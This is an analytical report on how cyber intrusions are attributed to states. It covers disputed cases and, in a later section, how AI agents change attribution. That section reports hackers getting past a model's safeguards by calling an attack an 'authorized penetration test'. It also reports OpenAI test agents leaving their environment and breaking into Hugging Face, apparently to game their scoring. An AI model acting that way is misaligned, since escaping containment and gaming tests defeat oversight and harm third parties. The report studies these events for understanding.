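The Cipher Brief points out that a successful false flag does not look like one. It is recorded as an attack by whoever was framed, so the known cases cannot show what share of deceptions investigators detect. Hijackings are probably the most likely to be missing from those cases, since Turla could take Indian files without leaving a trace at the institutions they came from. Microsoft acknowledges that its picture of Turla's work in India may be incomplete.

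Some hackers also remain unidentified after investigators recognise the trick. In 2015 a group that Kaspersky calls TigerMilk spied on Peruvian institutions with malware that carried the same stolen digital certificate as Stuxnet. The certificate had expired in 2010 and could no longer help the malware get past security checks, so Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade concluded that its only use was to shift the blame. They could not tell who TigerMilk was or how it had obtained the certificate.

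Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade were also unsure who was behind the Yemen Cyber Army, which published thousands of the Saudi foreign ministry's internal messages in 2015. Many researchers thought it was Iran. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade leaned towards the Russian group Fancy Bear because of the Yemen Cyber Army's choice of email and hosting providers, but admitted they had no solid proof. They also considered that the Russians might have helped an Iranian group.

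## What happened when attributions were publicly disputed?

The researchers who studied the Yemen Cyber Army could not decide whether Russia or Iran was behind it. In more prominent cases, a government or company named a culprit, others objected, and later evidence often showed who was right. The accusers usually identified the right state but were wrong more often about which of its agencies was responsible. The least reliable claims were early suspicions that officials never formally announced.

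### Sony Pictures: North Korea or an insider?

When the FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December 2014, it gave three reasons but did not state a confidence level. The malware shared code with earlier North Korean malware, it contained internet addresses that known North Korean servers had contacted, and the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources.

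Outside experts replied that hackers copy code and share servers, so none of this evidence ruled out another attacker. The hackers' first email to Sony's executives demanded money and did not mention *The Interview*, the comedy about killing North Korea's leader that had supposedly provoked the attack. The security company Norse suspected six people, including a former employee who had lost her job that May. She had a plausible motive, but Norse published nothing that tied her to the malware.

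On 7 January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said he had very high confidence in the attribution to North Korea. He said the hackers had sometimes forgotten to use proxy servers, exposing IP addresses that only North Koreans used. This was better evidence than the resemblance between the tools, but outsiders still had to trust the FBI about who used the addresses.

The Justice Department gave the fullest account on 6 September 2018, when it unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for a North Korean front company in China. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to get records from roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. An FBI agent's affidavit linked accounts hackers had used against Sony and Bangladesh's central bank to accounts Park used for his ordinary work.

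North Korea denies involvement and says Park does not exist, and no court has tried him. Still, nobody has since produced comparable evidence for the insider theory.

### The Democratic National Committee: the lone hacker

A day after CrowdStrike blamed two Russian groups for the Democratic National Committee breach in June 2016, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have broken in alone. He told a reporter he was Romanian, but he struggled to write in Romanian. The metadata of some documents he released listed the last editor, in Cyrillic, as Felix Edmundovich, the first name and patronymic of the founder of the Soviet secret police. Critics reasonably asked whether someone had planted such an obvious clue.

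Critics also objected that the FBI had relied on CrowdStrike's copies of the Democratic National Committee's servers instead of taking the machines. In December 2016 the American government published a list of suspicious internet addresses, but many belonged to the anonymity network Tor, so thousands of unrelated people might have used them. The next summer a group of retired intelligence officers argued that an insider had copied some of the files to a portable drive, because the timestamps implied a speed of about 23 megabytes per second, which they considered too fast for a transfer over the internet. But the hackers could have produced the same timestamps by copying the files between their own machines after the theft.

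CrowdStrike was less certain which agency was responsible than which country. At first it had only medium confidence that Fancy Bear, one of the two groups, belonged to the GRU. It raised its confidence to high in December 2016, after finding the group's malware in an app for Ukrainian artillery crews. It later had to correct its estimate of the share of guns Ukraine had lost, from 80% to between 15% and 20%. It had also suspected that the FSB ran the other group, Cozy Bear, which the American government later attributed to the SVR.

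On 13 July 2018, 25 months after Guccifer 2.0 appeared, American prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU's Units 26165 and 74455. According to the indictment, someone using a Moscow server run by Unit 74455 searched for English phrases including "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known" on the afternoon of 15 June 2016. About two hours later, Guccifer 2.0 used those phrases in his first blog post. This is hard to reconcile with his claim to be a lone Romanian.

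A forger who wanted to mislead CrowdStrike would have had no reason to leave search records on a GRU server. But prosecutors did not explain how they had obtained the records, and none of the officers has stood trial. The remaining official dispute is mostly about motive. In July 2025 the CIA released a review that criticised the agency's high confidence in the judgement that President Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win, but did not clear the GRU of the hacking.

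### Poland's grid: which Russian agency?

The dispute over the attack of 29 December 2025 was about which of two agencies of the same state was responsible. The companies and agencies that investigated the attack had seen different evidence.

| Who | What they examined | Whom they named |
|---|---|---|
| ESET | Malware that its software had blocked at an energy company | Sandworm (GRU), medium confidence |
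| Dragos | An incident it was helping to investigate | Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm, moderate confidence |
| CERT Polska | Logs and malware from several victims, and network traffic data | Static Tundra, a cluster linked to the FSB |
| Britain and EU member states | Not published | Centre 16 of the FSB |

**ESET's case for Sandworm.** On 23 January 2026 ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm based on the malware and the hackers' methods, and it explained its reasoning in a later technical report. The hackers had tried to erase files with a program ESET calls DynoWiper. It resembled ZOV, a program used against a Ukrainian financial institution the month before, and ESET attributes ZOV to Sandworm with high confidence. Both programs skip certain system folders and treat small files differently from large ones. As Sandworm often does, the hackers also distributed their program through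 Group Policy, a Windows feature that administrators use to change settings on every computer in a network.

ESET added that Sandworm frequently attacks energy companies and had spied on Polish ones before. It knew of no other recently active group that had used such malware in the European Union. One point against the attribution was that Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, for instance by disguising a 2022 attack on logistics companies as ransomware. ESET attributed only the destructive malware to Sandworm because it could not see how the hackers had first got in, and it said another group might have broken in first.

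Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* reaches much the same conclusion and compares the attack with earlier ones on Ukraine's grid. The Dragos and ESET findings may not be independent evidence of the GRU's involvement, since both companies compared the attack with the past activity of essentially the same group.

**CERT Polska's case for Static Tundra.** A week after ESET, CERT Polska attributed the attack to Static Tundra, mainly on the basis of the hackers' infrastructure. The hackers had worked through hijacked rented servers and Cisco routers. CERT Polska used commercial records of internet traffic to find more devices with almost identical characteristics, and consulted security companies about how the devices communicated. The pattern largely matched a relay network that Cisco and the FBI had described in 2025 and linked to Static Tundra. CERT Polska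 named the cluster but not an intelligence agency. Analysts connect Static Tundra to the FSB's Centre 16 (The Hacker News, 2026).

CERT Polska had also compared the malware with Sandworm's. It agreed that DynoWiper had some of the same behaviour and general design, but considered the similarity too weak for an attribution. The script that distributed DynoWiper used a Sandworm technique but shared none of Sandworm's code. ESET reported nearly the same about the script, so the two disagreed more about how strongly the evidence pointed to Sandworm than about the evidence itself.

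CERT Polska found no distinctive features in a second destructive program, LazyWiper, that would help identify the hackers, and believes they had a language model write much of it. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part in the attack.

ESET's point about which groups use destructive malware in the EU gives a reasonable starting estimate, but it would mislead investigators the first time another group tried sabotage. If CERT Polska is right, Static Tundra was such a group, since nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before.

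### How malware and servers can point to different agencies

Two teams may have had the same idea independently. Erasing the Windows folder too early may crash the computer before the program has destroyed anything else, so any competent programmer might skip that folder. Sandworm's use of Group Policy had also been public knowledge for years, so it would have been easy to imitate, deliberately or not.

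Another possibility is that one group broke in and another carried out the sabotage. ESET has documented such a handover in Ukraine, where UAC-0099 broke into a grain company through a deceptive email in July 2025 and Sandworm erased the company's data two months later (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*). ESET could not tell which group had mainly operated one of the backdoors. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) warns that attribution is harder when groups share access.

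The Polish evidence fits less well with a handover, in which the FSB's hackers would have broken in and then left the sabotage to Sandworm. Investigators would expect the infrastructure to change before the attack in that case, but CERT Polska found that relays resembling Static Tundra's carried traffic from the break-in through to the destruction. One server logged in to several victims' networks and also launched DynoWiper.

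One group may have handed access to another earlier in the intrusion. Intruders were in the large heating plant's network between March and July 2025 and stole its password database. CERT Polska could not confirm that the hackers who were there late in the year were the same people, though it thought a single patient group more likely. The addresses it published all date from November and December, so if two groups were involved, the match with Static Tundra concerns the one that carried out the sabotage. ESET had suggested Sandworm for that part.

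The FSB could also have used a program written by the GRU, but this would have required close cooperation. The hackers changed DynoWiper and rebuilt it twice on the day of the attack, after ESET's software had interfered with the first version, so they must have had the source code or a programmer on call, and not just a finished copy of the program.

None of this rules out Sandworm. The two agencies could share relays as well as code, and CERT Polska called the overlap in infrastructure large but not complete. The public evidence favours the FSB, but less strongly than the governments' later certainty would suggest.

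### The governments' answer, and whether the companies accepted it

On 13 July 2026, 164 days after CERT Polska opened the dispute, the UK government and EU member states blamed Centre 16. They published no technical evidence for that choice. The EU's statement, quoted by the Kyiv Independent, described Centre 16 as "controlling a variety of cyber threat groups", which leaves open who carried out the intrusion.

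The Record reports that the United States and agencies from a dozen allied countries issued a technical warning the same day. They wrote that Centre 16's hackers were scanning the internet for devices with default or weak passwords. The hackers in Poland had used default passwords to log in to many industrial devices, but many other intruders use the same method. France published a report on how Centre 16 is organised, including 11 interception centres and a unit that targets France. The report helps to show what the agency can do, but it is not evidence that the agency attacked Poland.

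The British announcement also appears to misstate the possible damage, saying that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska reported that the large plant supplied *heat* to almost half a million customers, and that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the power system. The apparent error has no bearing on who was responsible, but it is a reason to prefer CERT Polska's account where the two differ.

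Neither ESET nor Dragos has announced that it was wrong. After CERT Polska published its findings, ESET repeated its medium-confidence attribution in its report on October 2025 to March 2026. The contents list of ESET's next report, for April to September, has no entry on the attack. Dragos contributed to MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques. On 31 July, more than two weeks after the governments' statements, that entry still listed both the FSB and the GRU.

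The companies may be waiting for evidence, or may see no commercial reason to reopen the question. They did not promise certainty, and some medium-confidence judgements should be expected to turn out wrong. Only Moscow disputed which country was responsible. President Putin had called European accusations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless the month before the announcement.

The victims of one attack did not at first realise that they had been attacked. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how a steam turbine stopped at a smaller heating plant during maintenance. The plant's managers assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks that day. The hackers had reset the plant's communication devices and given them unreachable addresses,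 as had happened at the wind and solar farms. This is evidence of a common culprit, though CERT Polska did not revisit who it was.

### China's counter-accusations

China has answered American accusations with denials, alternative explanations and accusations of its own. Its claims deserve the same test as American ones, which is whether the published evidence distinguishes the accused from other possible culprits. They could be true in principle, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei.

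**Volt Typhoon.** In three reports in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention. In April it argued that the group was a ransomware gang called Dark Power, because the two were linked to some of the same internet addresses. But unrelated hackers often use the same address, and a ransomware gang has little reason to stay hidden in a water utility's network for months. In July the centre accused American intelligence agencies of exaggerating the threat to win money and surveillance powers from Congress. That could be a motive to exaggerate, but it doesn't explain the intrusions.

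Its October report cited Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks had exposed in 2017. Marble disguises text inside malware, and its code included examples in Chinese and Russian. The leak is good evidence that the CIA could hide the origin of its malware. But Volt Typhoon rarely used malware, so Marble would have had little to disguise.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The American delegation reportedly took this as a tacit admission and a warning. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and China continues to deny responsibility in public.

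In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time. The ministry said the NSA had taken over employees' phones from March 2022 and later used 42 hacking tools on the centre's network. Chinese investigators published a technical report that compared one of the tools with DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit. The resemblance makes the NSA a reasonable suspect, but other hackers could have adapted DanderSpritz after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in 2017.

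China's foreign ministry rejected the American account of QTFY the day after its publication in August 2026. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said the American statement "lacks evidence" (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*, in the state newspaper Global Times). Lin offered no other explanation for the domain names and email accounts that connected the hackers to a company in Nanjing. He complained that the United States had never answered China's accusation about the time centre, but a government's failure to answer an accusation doesn't prove it in either case.

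Feng also quotes an unnamed expert who accuses an American group, NightEagle, of stealing secrets from Chinese companies that work on semiconductors and large language models. Such thefts would be plausible, but the article includes no malware sample or server address that readers could use to check the claim. The security company 360 says its analysis of attacks on the 2025 Asian Winter Games found clues pointing to an NSA unit, but the article does not describe those clues.

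| Claim | Published evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon works for China (US and allies) | Detailed methods, and separate tracking by several companies | A real hacking group; the public evidence for who gives its orders is thinner |
| Volt Typhoon is an American invention (China) | Overlapping addresses and a leaked CIA tool | The CIA could disguise malware, not that it did so here |
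| The NSA broke into the time centre (China) | Dates, descriptions of tools and a resemblance to leaked code | The NSA is a plausible suspect |
| A Nanjing company runs QTFY (US) | Domains, email accounts, a timeline and a sworn affidavit | The link to the company, but not a customer for each intrusion |
| The QTFY accusation is false (China) | None in the foreign ministry's reply | Nothing beyond the denial |

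By this test the American cases are stronger, mainly because companies outside the government have investigated the same groups. The case on Volt Typhoon is weaker than the one on QTFY. In their 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon, the agencies explained in detail how the hackers operated, but said much less about how they knew that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

### When the first suspicion was wrong

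In February 1998 hackers broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

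Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise, after the Solaris operating system on the compromised machines. They traced the connections through other networks and obtained court orders to monitor them. On 25 February, about three weeks after the military first noticed the intrusions, the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. In March Israeli police arrested their mentor, 18-year-old Ehud Tenenbaum. All three later pleaded guilty.

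The officials had given too much weight to the timing and to the last relay before the victim. The teenagers had used a well-known flaw that could be exploited without a government's resources. The government had never formally accused Iraq, so it had nothing to retract, and the case would not appear in a list of mistaken public attributions.

The managers of the Polish heating plant had mistaken an attacker for a contractor. An Illinois intelligence centre made the opposite mistake in November 2011, when it reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a water utility and burned out a pump. The login from Russia in the utility's records came from its own contractor, who had checked the system at the company's request while on a family holiday there. A phone call to him could have cleared this up. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an intrusion and corrected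 the report within two weeks.

### What settled the disputes

| Dispute | The question | What settled it, or came closest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Iraq or individuals? | Court-ordered monitoring and searches | About 3 weeks from discovery |
| Illinois water utility | Was there an attack? | The contractor's own account | Under 2 weeks from the report |
| Sony Pictures | North Korea or an insider? | Account records obtained with warrants | Almost 45 months from the accusation |
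| Democratic National Committee | Russia or a lone hacker? | Searches on a GRU server, and payment records | 25 months from the hacker's claim |
| Poland's grid | FSB or GRU? | A joint government attribution without published evidence | 164 days, with the companies' views unchanged |
| Volt Typhoon | China or an American invention? | Nothing that both sides accept | Open since April 2024 |

Records of what people did with their accounts, money and computers were more persuasive than similarities between malware. Such records are hard to forge because they connect a person to an intrusion through many separate events. Investigators need warrants, foreign police or spies to get them, which is one reason the Sony and DNC disputes lasted so long. Exposing a forged clue can be much quicker, as with Olympic Destroyer, but it clears a suspect without identifying the attacker.

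The Sony and DNC attributions are less firmly settled than the Solar Sunrise one, because the Solar Sunrise hackers admitted what they had done. The Sony and DNC charges persuaded most specialists, but no defendant has challenged the evidence in court. People who distrust the American government can still reject any claim that depends on its word.

In these disputes, no later evidence has overturned a government's formal choice of state, but identifying the agency or unit responsible has been harder. Officials privately suspected Iraq in 1998, and Islamic State was briefly believed to have attacked TV5Monde, but both mistakes came before any formal attribution. Among the agency and unit attributions, Kaspersky's clues in the Olympic case led to the wrong GRU team, CrowdStrike guessed the wrong service for Cozy Bear, and either ESET or the governments may be wrong about Poland.

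A government can protest to Moscow without knowing which service was responsible. It needs to know before it sanctions a particular unit, and it needs still better evidence to charge a named officer. Mistakes about individuals would be the hardest to discover, because the accused rarely come to court to contest the charges.

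## Does AI make intrusions harder or easier to attribute?

AI makes an intruder's habits, code and language easier to fake or change, but these were already among the weaker clues. It also creates a new kind of evidence, the instructions an intruder gives to an AI model. These resemble the account records that made the American cases over Sony and the Democratic National Committee persuasive. Whether investigators see the instructions depends largely on whose computers run the model.

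### Imitating a group from its public profile

MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking techniques, has a page on how each well-known hacking group usually works. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely AI agents could follow these pages. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and decide from the results what to do next. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and based its instructions on the pages for five groups: Russia's Fancy Bear, Cozy Bear and Sandworm, China's APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus.

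The agents attacked two practice networks, one resembling a company's and one a military organisation's. A second AI agent defended the network and had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten firewalls. There were 20 runs of about six hours each, one for every combination of five groups, two networks and two defending models. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network, but the defenders stopped or stalled them in all ten runs on the military one. The researchers say longer runs would not have changed the results, because the attackers on the military network had run out of options and were repeating the same scans well before the end.

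For the ten successful runs, the researchers compared the techniques each agent used with those listed on the page of the group it was imitating. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques were on that page, a share they call precision. They conclude that an investigator could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

The precision figure alone does not establish that, because groups share many techniques. Suppose an agent imitating Fancy Bear uses 20 techniques, and 14 of them are on Fancy Bear's page, so its precision is 70%. If 13 of the 20 are also on Cozy Bear's page, the agent would score 65% as an imitation of Cozy Bear, and an analyst could hardly tell which group it was meant to be. A better test would give analysts the traces and ask them to name the group.

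The agents also resembled one another in a way that no group's profile called for. In 8 of the 10 successful runs, they took over Velociraptor, the defender's program for managing computers, and used it to control the machines they had compromised. Balassone and colleagues expect intruders who use the same AI to look alike, especially in the early stages of an intrusion, whoever they work for. Techniques would then be weaker evidence of who was responsible, even if no intruder were trying to frame another.

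An investigator who can compare servers, timing and intelligence as well as techniques would be harder to fool. An AI agent that has read a group's page does not have the group's source code or access to its servers, and it cannot change what an informant has heard. In the Polish case, CERT Polska was not persuaded by techniques that Sandworm had made famous, because the servers pointed to another group. Anyone framing Fancy Bear would also have to attack the kinds of victims that interest Fancy Bear, perhaps for months. An AI agent could do some of that work cheaply, so forgeries may become more consistent than those described earlier. They are most likely to mislead companies that see only one victim's network and have little besides techniques to compare.

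### Skill, code and language as clues

Investigators often take a skilled intrusion as a sign that a state was involved. AI weakens this inference by letting more people carry out difficult intrusions. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, coordinates several AI agents that look for weaknesses in a network, break in and take data. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that people with little technical expertise can use it to run complex intrusions against several targets at once.

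Suppose ten groups could have carried out an intrusion, and eight of them work for states. If each group is equally likely to be responsible, the odds are 4 to 1 that a state was behind it. If AI tools allow another 30 criminal groups to carry out the same intrusion, only 8 of the 40 candidates work for states, and the odds fall to 1 to 4. Investigators would then need evidence 16 times as strong to be as sure as before.

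The choice of victim still helps with attribution, since few criminals want files from a nuclear safety agency. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that in an AI-driven campaign in Taiwan, a capable person had still chosen the target and set the objective.

Shared code also becomes less useful as evidence if intruders can replace it quickly. In August 2026 Lawfare, a national security publication, reported that a group called SilkParasite was creating more families of malware, partly to make attribution harder. The security company Bitdefender had published details of the group's malware. That would once have set the group back significantly, but Lawfare predicted that it would return relatively quickly because AI had sped up its development work. Balassone and colleagues also cite Google's finding that at least five malware families, linked to Fancy Bear and other groups,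 use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. Two copies of such a program may have little code in common.

Language mistakes will probably become rarer too. The clumsy Polish in the WhisperGate operation and Guccifer 2.0's poor Romanian each made a false identity less believable, and a current language model would have written either language much better.

But careless use of AI can leave new clues. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* describes how Earth Krahang, a group it considers aligned with China, used AI to improve a published exploit. The AI's code comments were in simplified Chinese, which suggested where the operator came from. The group had also installed Trae, an AI programming tool made by China's ByteDance, on its command server. Both clues are easy to fake, since an operator can ask a model for comments in any language and anyone can install Trae.

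### What the company behind the model can see

A real intruder who repeated Balassone and colleagues' experiment with the same model would have to instruct it to behave like Fancy Bear, and would have to send those instructions to Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts its models. Those instructions would be far better evidence of a false flag than anything Kaspersky had in the Olympic case.

Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign using what it could see of its customers' activity. On 13 November 2025 it announced that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. It was highly confident that the hackers were Chinese and state-sponsored, according to Sabo (2025), in *Anthropic Says Chinese Hackers Used AI to Attack 30 Organizations*. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that Anthropic said Claude had automated 80–90% of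 the campaign.

In such a case, the company can see the attacker's accounts and prompts. The prompts may include the names of targets, the operator's aims and failed attempts, and their timing shows when the operator was working. The company can also use them to link intrusions at organisations that have no contact with each other. A victim would normally see only the part of the campaign that reached its own network.

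These records don't necessarily identify the operator's employer. An account may carry a false name or belong to someone else, and a hacker doesn't have to tell a chatbot who employs him. Anthropic therefore had to link a group's activity to a government, as Mandiant did with APT1. Mandiant published its reasoning in detail, but outsiders mostly had to take Anthropic's confidence on trust. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that some experts thought Anthropic could have explained more about how the operation worked and shared material such as sample prompts.

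News reports also differed on how large a role the state had. Taipei Times (2025) wrote that researchers had "linked" the operation to the Chinese government, while Sabo's article opens by calling it a cyberattack by a foreign government. "State-sponsored" could also describe a contractor like i-Soon.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the independent evaluator METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could hardly have worked that out from its own logs. The case shows that investigators can learn a lot from the records of whoever ran the agents, but a foreign intelligence service would not give them access to its records.

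### Models that nobody else is watching

Just Security points out that Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign only because the hackers had used a proprietary model, which runs on computers its owner controls. Many hackers now use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others use models hosted by companies that American investigators cannot compel to hand over records.

| How the intruder runs the model | Who may have the prompts | How investigators could get them |
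|---|---|---|
| Through an American company | The company | The company finds them itself, or prosecutors demand them |
| Through a Chinese company | The company | With Chinese cooperation, or by spying |
| As a download, on the intruder's own or a rented server | The intruder | By seizing the server, breaking into it or finding it exposed |

In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that the middle case favours hackers because the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. China's security services might still see records of this use, but they have no interest in exposing their own hackers.

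In the Taiwan campaign, investigators got hold of the intruders' files. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the intrusion lasted from 1 to 4 July 2026 and came in 12 waves. Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. The hackers had built their tool from two open-source programs and ran up to eight agents at a time. Lee reports that they got around the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an "authorized penetration test", a break-in that a network's owner has ordered to check its defences.

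*Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company Dream recovered the AI agents' "complete operational workspace" and used it to reconstruct the campaign against Taiwan. Investigators rarely get so much, since intruders usually leave only the results of their decisions on a victim's computers. Even so, Dream could not determine which model the hackers had used, and it did not name a group. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that internal communications linked to the operation were in simplified Chinese, which suggested that the operators were probably connected to China.

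Simplified characters are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, so they make a Taiwanese culprit less likely. Together with the targets, they make China a reasonable suspect. But they do not show whether the intruder was a ministry, a contractor or a freelance hacker, and the intruder could have planted them. Other researchers cannot easily check the evidence, because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

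Taiwan's government was more cautious in public than the press about blaming China. It detected the attacks in July and issued alerts from 20 July, 16 days after the last recorded activity. On 13 August, a day after Dream's report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that the attacks came from an "overseas source" and that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents. The ministry said it had fully investigated the source, but its statement did not mention China. CyberScoop's report on Dream's findings referred to "suspected Chinese hackers".

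Knowing the model would not have helped much unless someone could match it to an account. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, also could not always tell which model Chinese state-linked groups were using, according to OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. It still attributed the activity to those groups, and found that they had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI.

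Intruders may also divide the work between models. In July 2026 the security company Deepwatch described a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which hackers used the Chinese model DeepSeek for planning and Claude Code to carry out the commands. Anthropic might have had records of the commands if the hackers used its service to carry them out. Analysts attributed the campaign "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators", which leaves unclear whether they were confident that the state was involved or only suspected it.

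### ARTEX and the intrusions into American agencies

The most prominent AI-assisted intrusions so far have hit the American government. On 4 December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several of them, as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). The hackers used ARTEX.

Officials were more confident about some intrusions than others. They were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Officials and outside experts said only that China was likely involved in the intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The CIA declined to comment, and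 the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not answer the newspaper's questions.

The public dates are approximate. Inquisitr, citing *The Independent*, places an attack on the FBI in late November and the CIA intrusion shortly afterwards. The *Times* had already reported the CIA intrusion in November, when early signs pointed to China. If these dates are right, officials were suggesting in the press within about two weeks that China was responsible, though their remarks were not a formal attribution.

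The use of ARTEX in all three attacks is weaker evidence of Chinese involvement than the *New York Post* suggested when it considered this a major sign (as relayed by Inquisitr). A Chinese engineer wrote ARTEX, and Microsoft has said that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use it. But three weeks earlier the FBI had warned that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had been using it since at least August. They included thieves who took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

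Suppose that hackers working for China use ARTEX in half of their intrusions and everyone else uses it in a quarter of theirs. Finding ARTEX would then double the odds that China was responsible, which raises an initial suspicion of 20% to only 33%. Knowing which model the hackers used with ARTEX adds little, because ARTEX has no model of its own and its users mostly connect it to Chinese ones. The FBI cites these models' low cost and lack of safeguards, which would appeal equally to a criminal in another country.

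Officials therefore probably had other evidence. According to Inquisitr, they grew more confident after investigating the breaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that the Texas security company SpyCloud had studied a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. A server can connect several intrusions to one operator, which is harder to do with a public tool that may have thousands of users.

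CrowdStrike had already linked an ARTEX campaign to a group it calls VAPOR PANDA, using "Panda" as its label for groups it connects to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. So using a common tool does not hide a group that leaves other traces.

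ARTEX may even help investigators by making intrusions easier to notice. Some of its users have gone from choosing a target to getting privileged access in under three hours, but the FBI notes that its traffic is noisy and may trigger alerts. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said that ARTEX's users give up stealth and depth for speed. A victim that notices an intrusion within days still has the detailed records that BRICKSTORM's victims had often lost. Patient spies can avoid the noisy traffic by using AI only for preparation or by telling their AI agents to work slowly.

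The exposed control panels are another weakness. The FBI knows which models are most popular because researchers have examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. An attacker who uses AI agents against many victims at once may keep evidence of all those attacks in one place.

### AI as the investigator's assistant

Investigators can use language models too, particularly to search the thousands of reports that companies have published about hacking groups. Rani and Shukla (2025) built AURA, a system of several AI agents, for this purpose. An analyst describes an intrusion in ordinary language, and AURA returns the most likely group and an explanation.

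AURA first picks out details such as techniques, malware and dates, and replaces vague references like "this group" with the name used earlier in the conversation. It converts the question and the reports in its library into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieves the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Another agent checks whether these passages are relevant, and if they aren't, AURA searches the web. A final agent compares the evidence with known groups, chooses one and explains the choice.

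Rani and Shukla report high consistency in tests on recent campaigns and explanations in line with experts' reasoning. An analyst can check an explanation against the passages it relies on, which is an advantage over the malware classifiers described earlier. But a system can be consistently wrong, and campaigns that companies have already attributed are easier than new ones because the library or the web may contain the answer.

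Like some of those classifiers, AURA selects the culprit from a set of known groups, so it may attribute a new group's intrusion to a known one and justify the choice fluently. Mezzi and others, cited by Balassone and colleagues, found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples.

The profiles that help AURA recognise a group are much the same as those Balassone and colleagues used to imitate one. An intruder who copies a group's public profile will therefore look most convincing to a system that relies on public profiles. Analysts can reduce this risk by using AURA to find earlier cases worth comparing, then checking the suggested group against unpublished evidence, such as the victim's own traffic records or a hosting company's payment data.

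## Does the risk of being identified restrain states?

Better attribution restrains a state only if its leaders expect to pay for what their hackers do. To deter an intrusion, the expected cost has to exceed the expected gain:

*chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of a response × cost of the response > gain from the intrusion*

Suppose an attacker sees a 50% chance that the victim will notice the intrusion, a 60% chance that investigators will identify the right state if the victim notices, and a 30% chance that the victim's government will respond once the state is identified. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%, so deterrence would require a punishment that harms the attacker more than 11 times as much as the intrusion benefits it. The chance would rise only to 15% if investigators always identified the right state, but to 30% if instead the government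 always responded once they had.

Identification has to be good enough for a government to act on, which is a lower standard than a court would require. The response can range from a diplomatic protest to an air strike. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes this as apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat with immediate military force. States can also gain a great deal from an intrusion. According to the same paper, China stole plans for the American F-35 fighter from a contractor and used them to build a similar aircraft faster and more cheaply.

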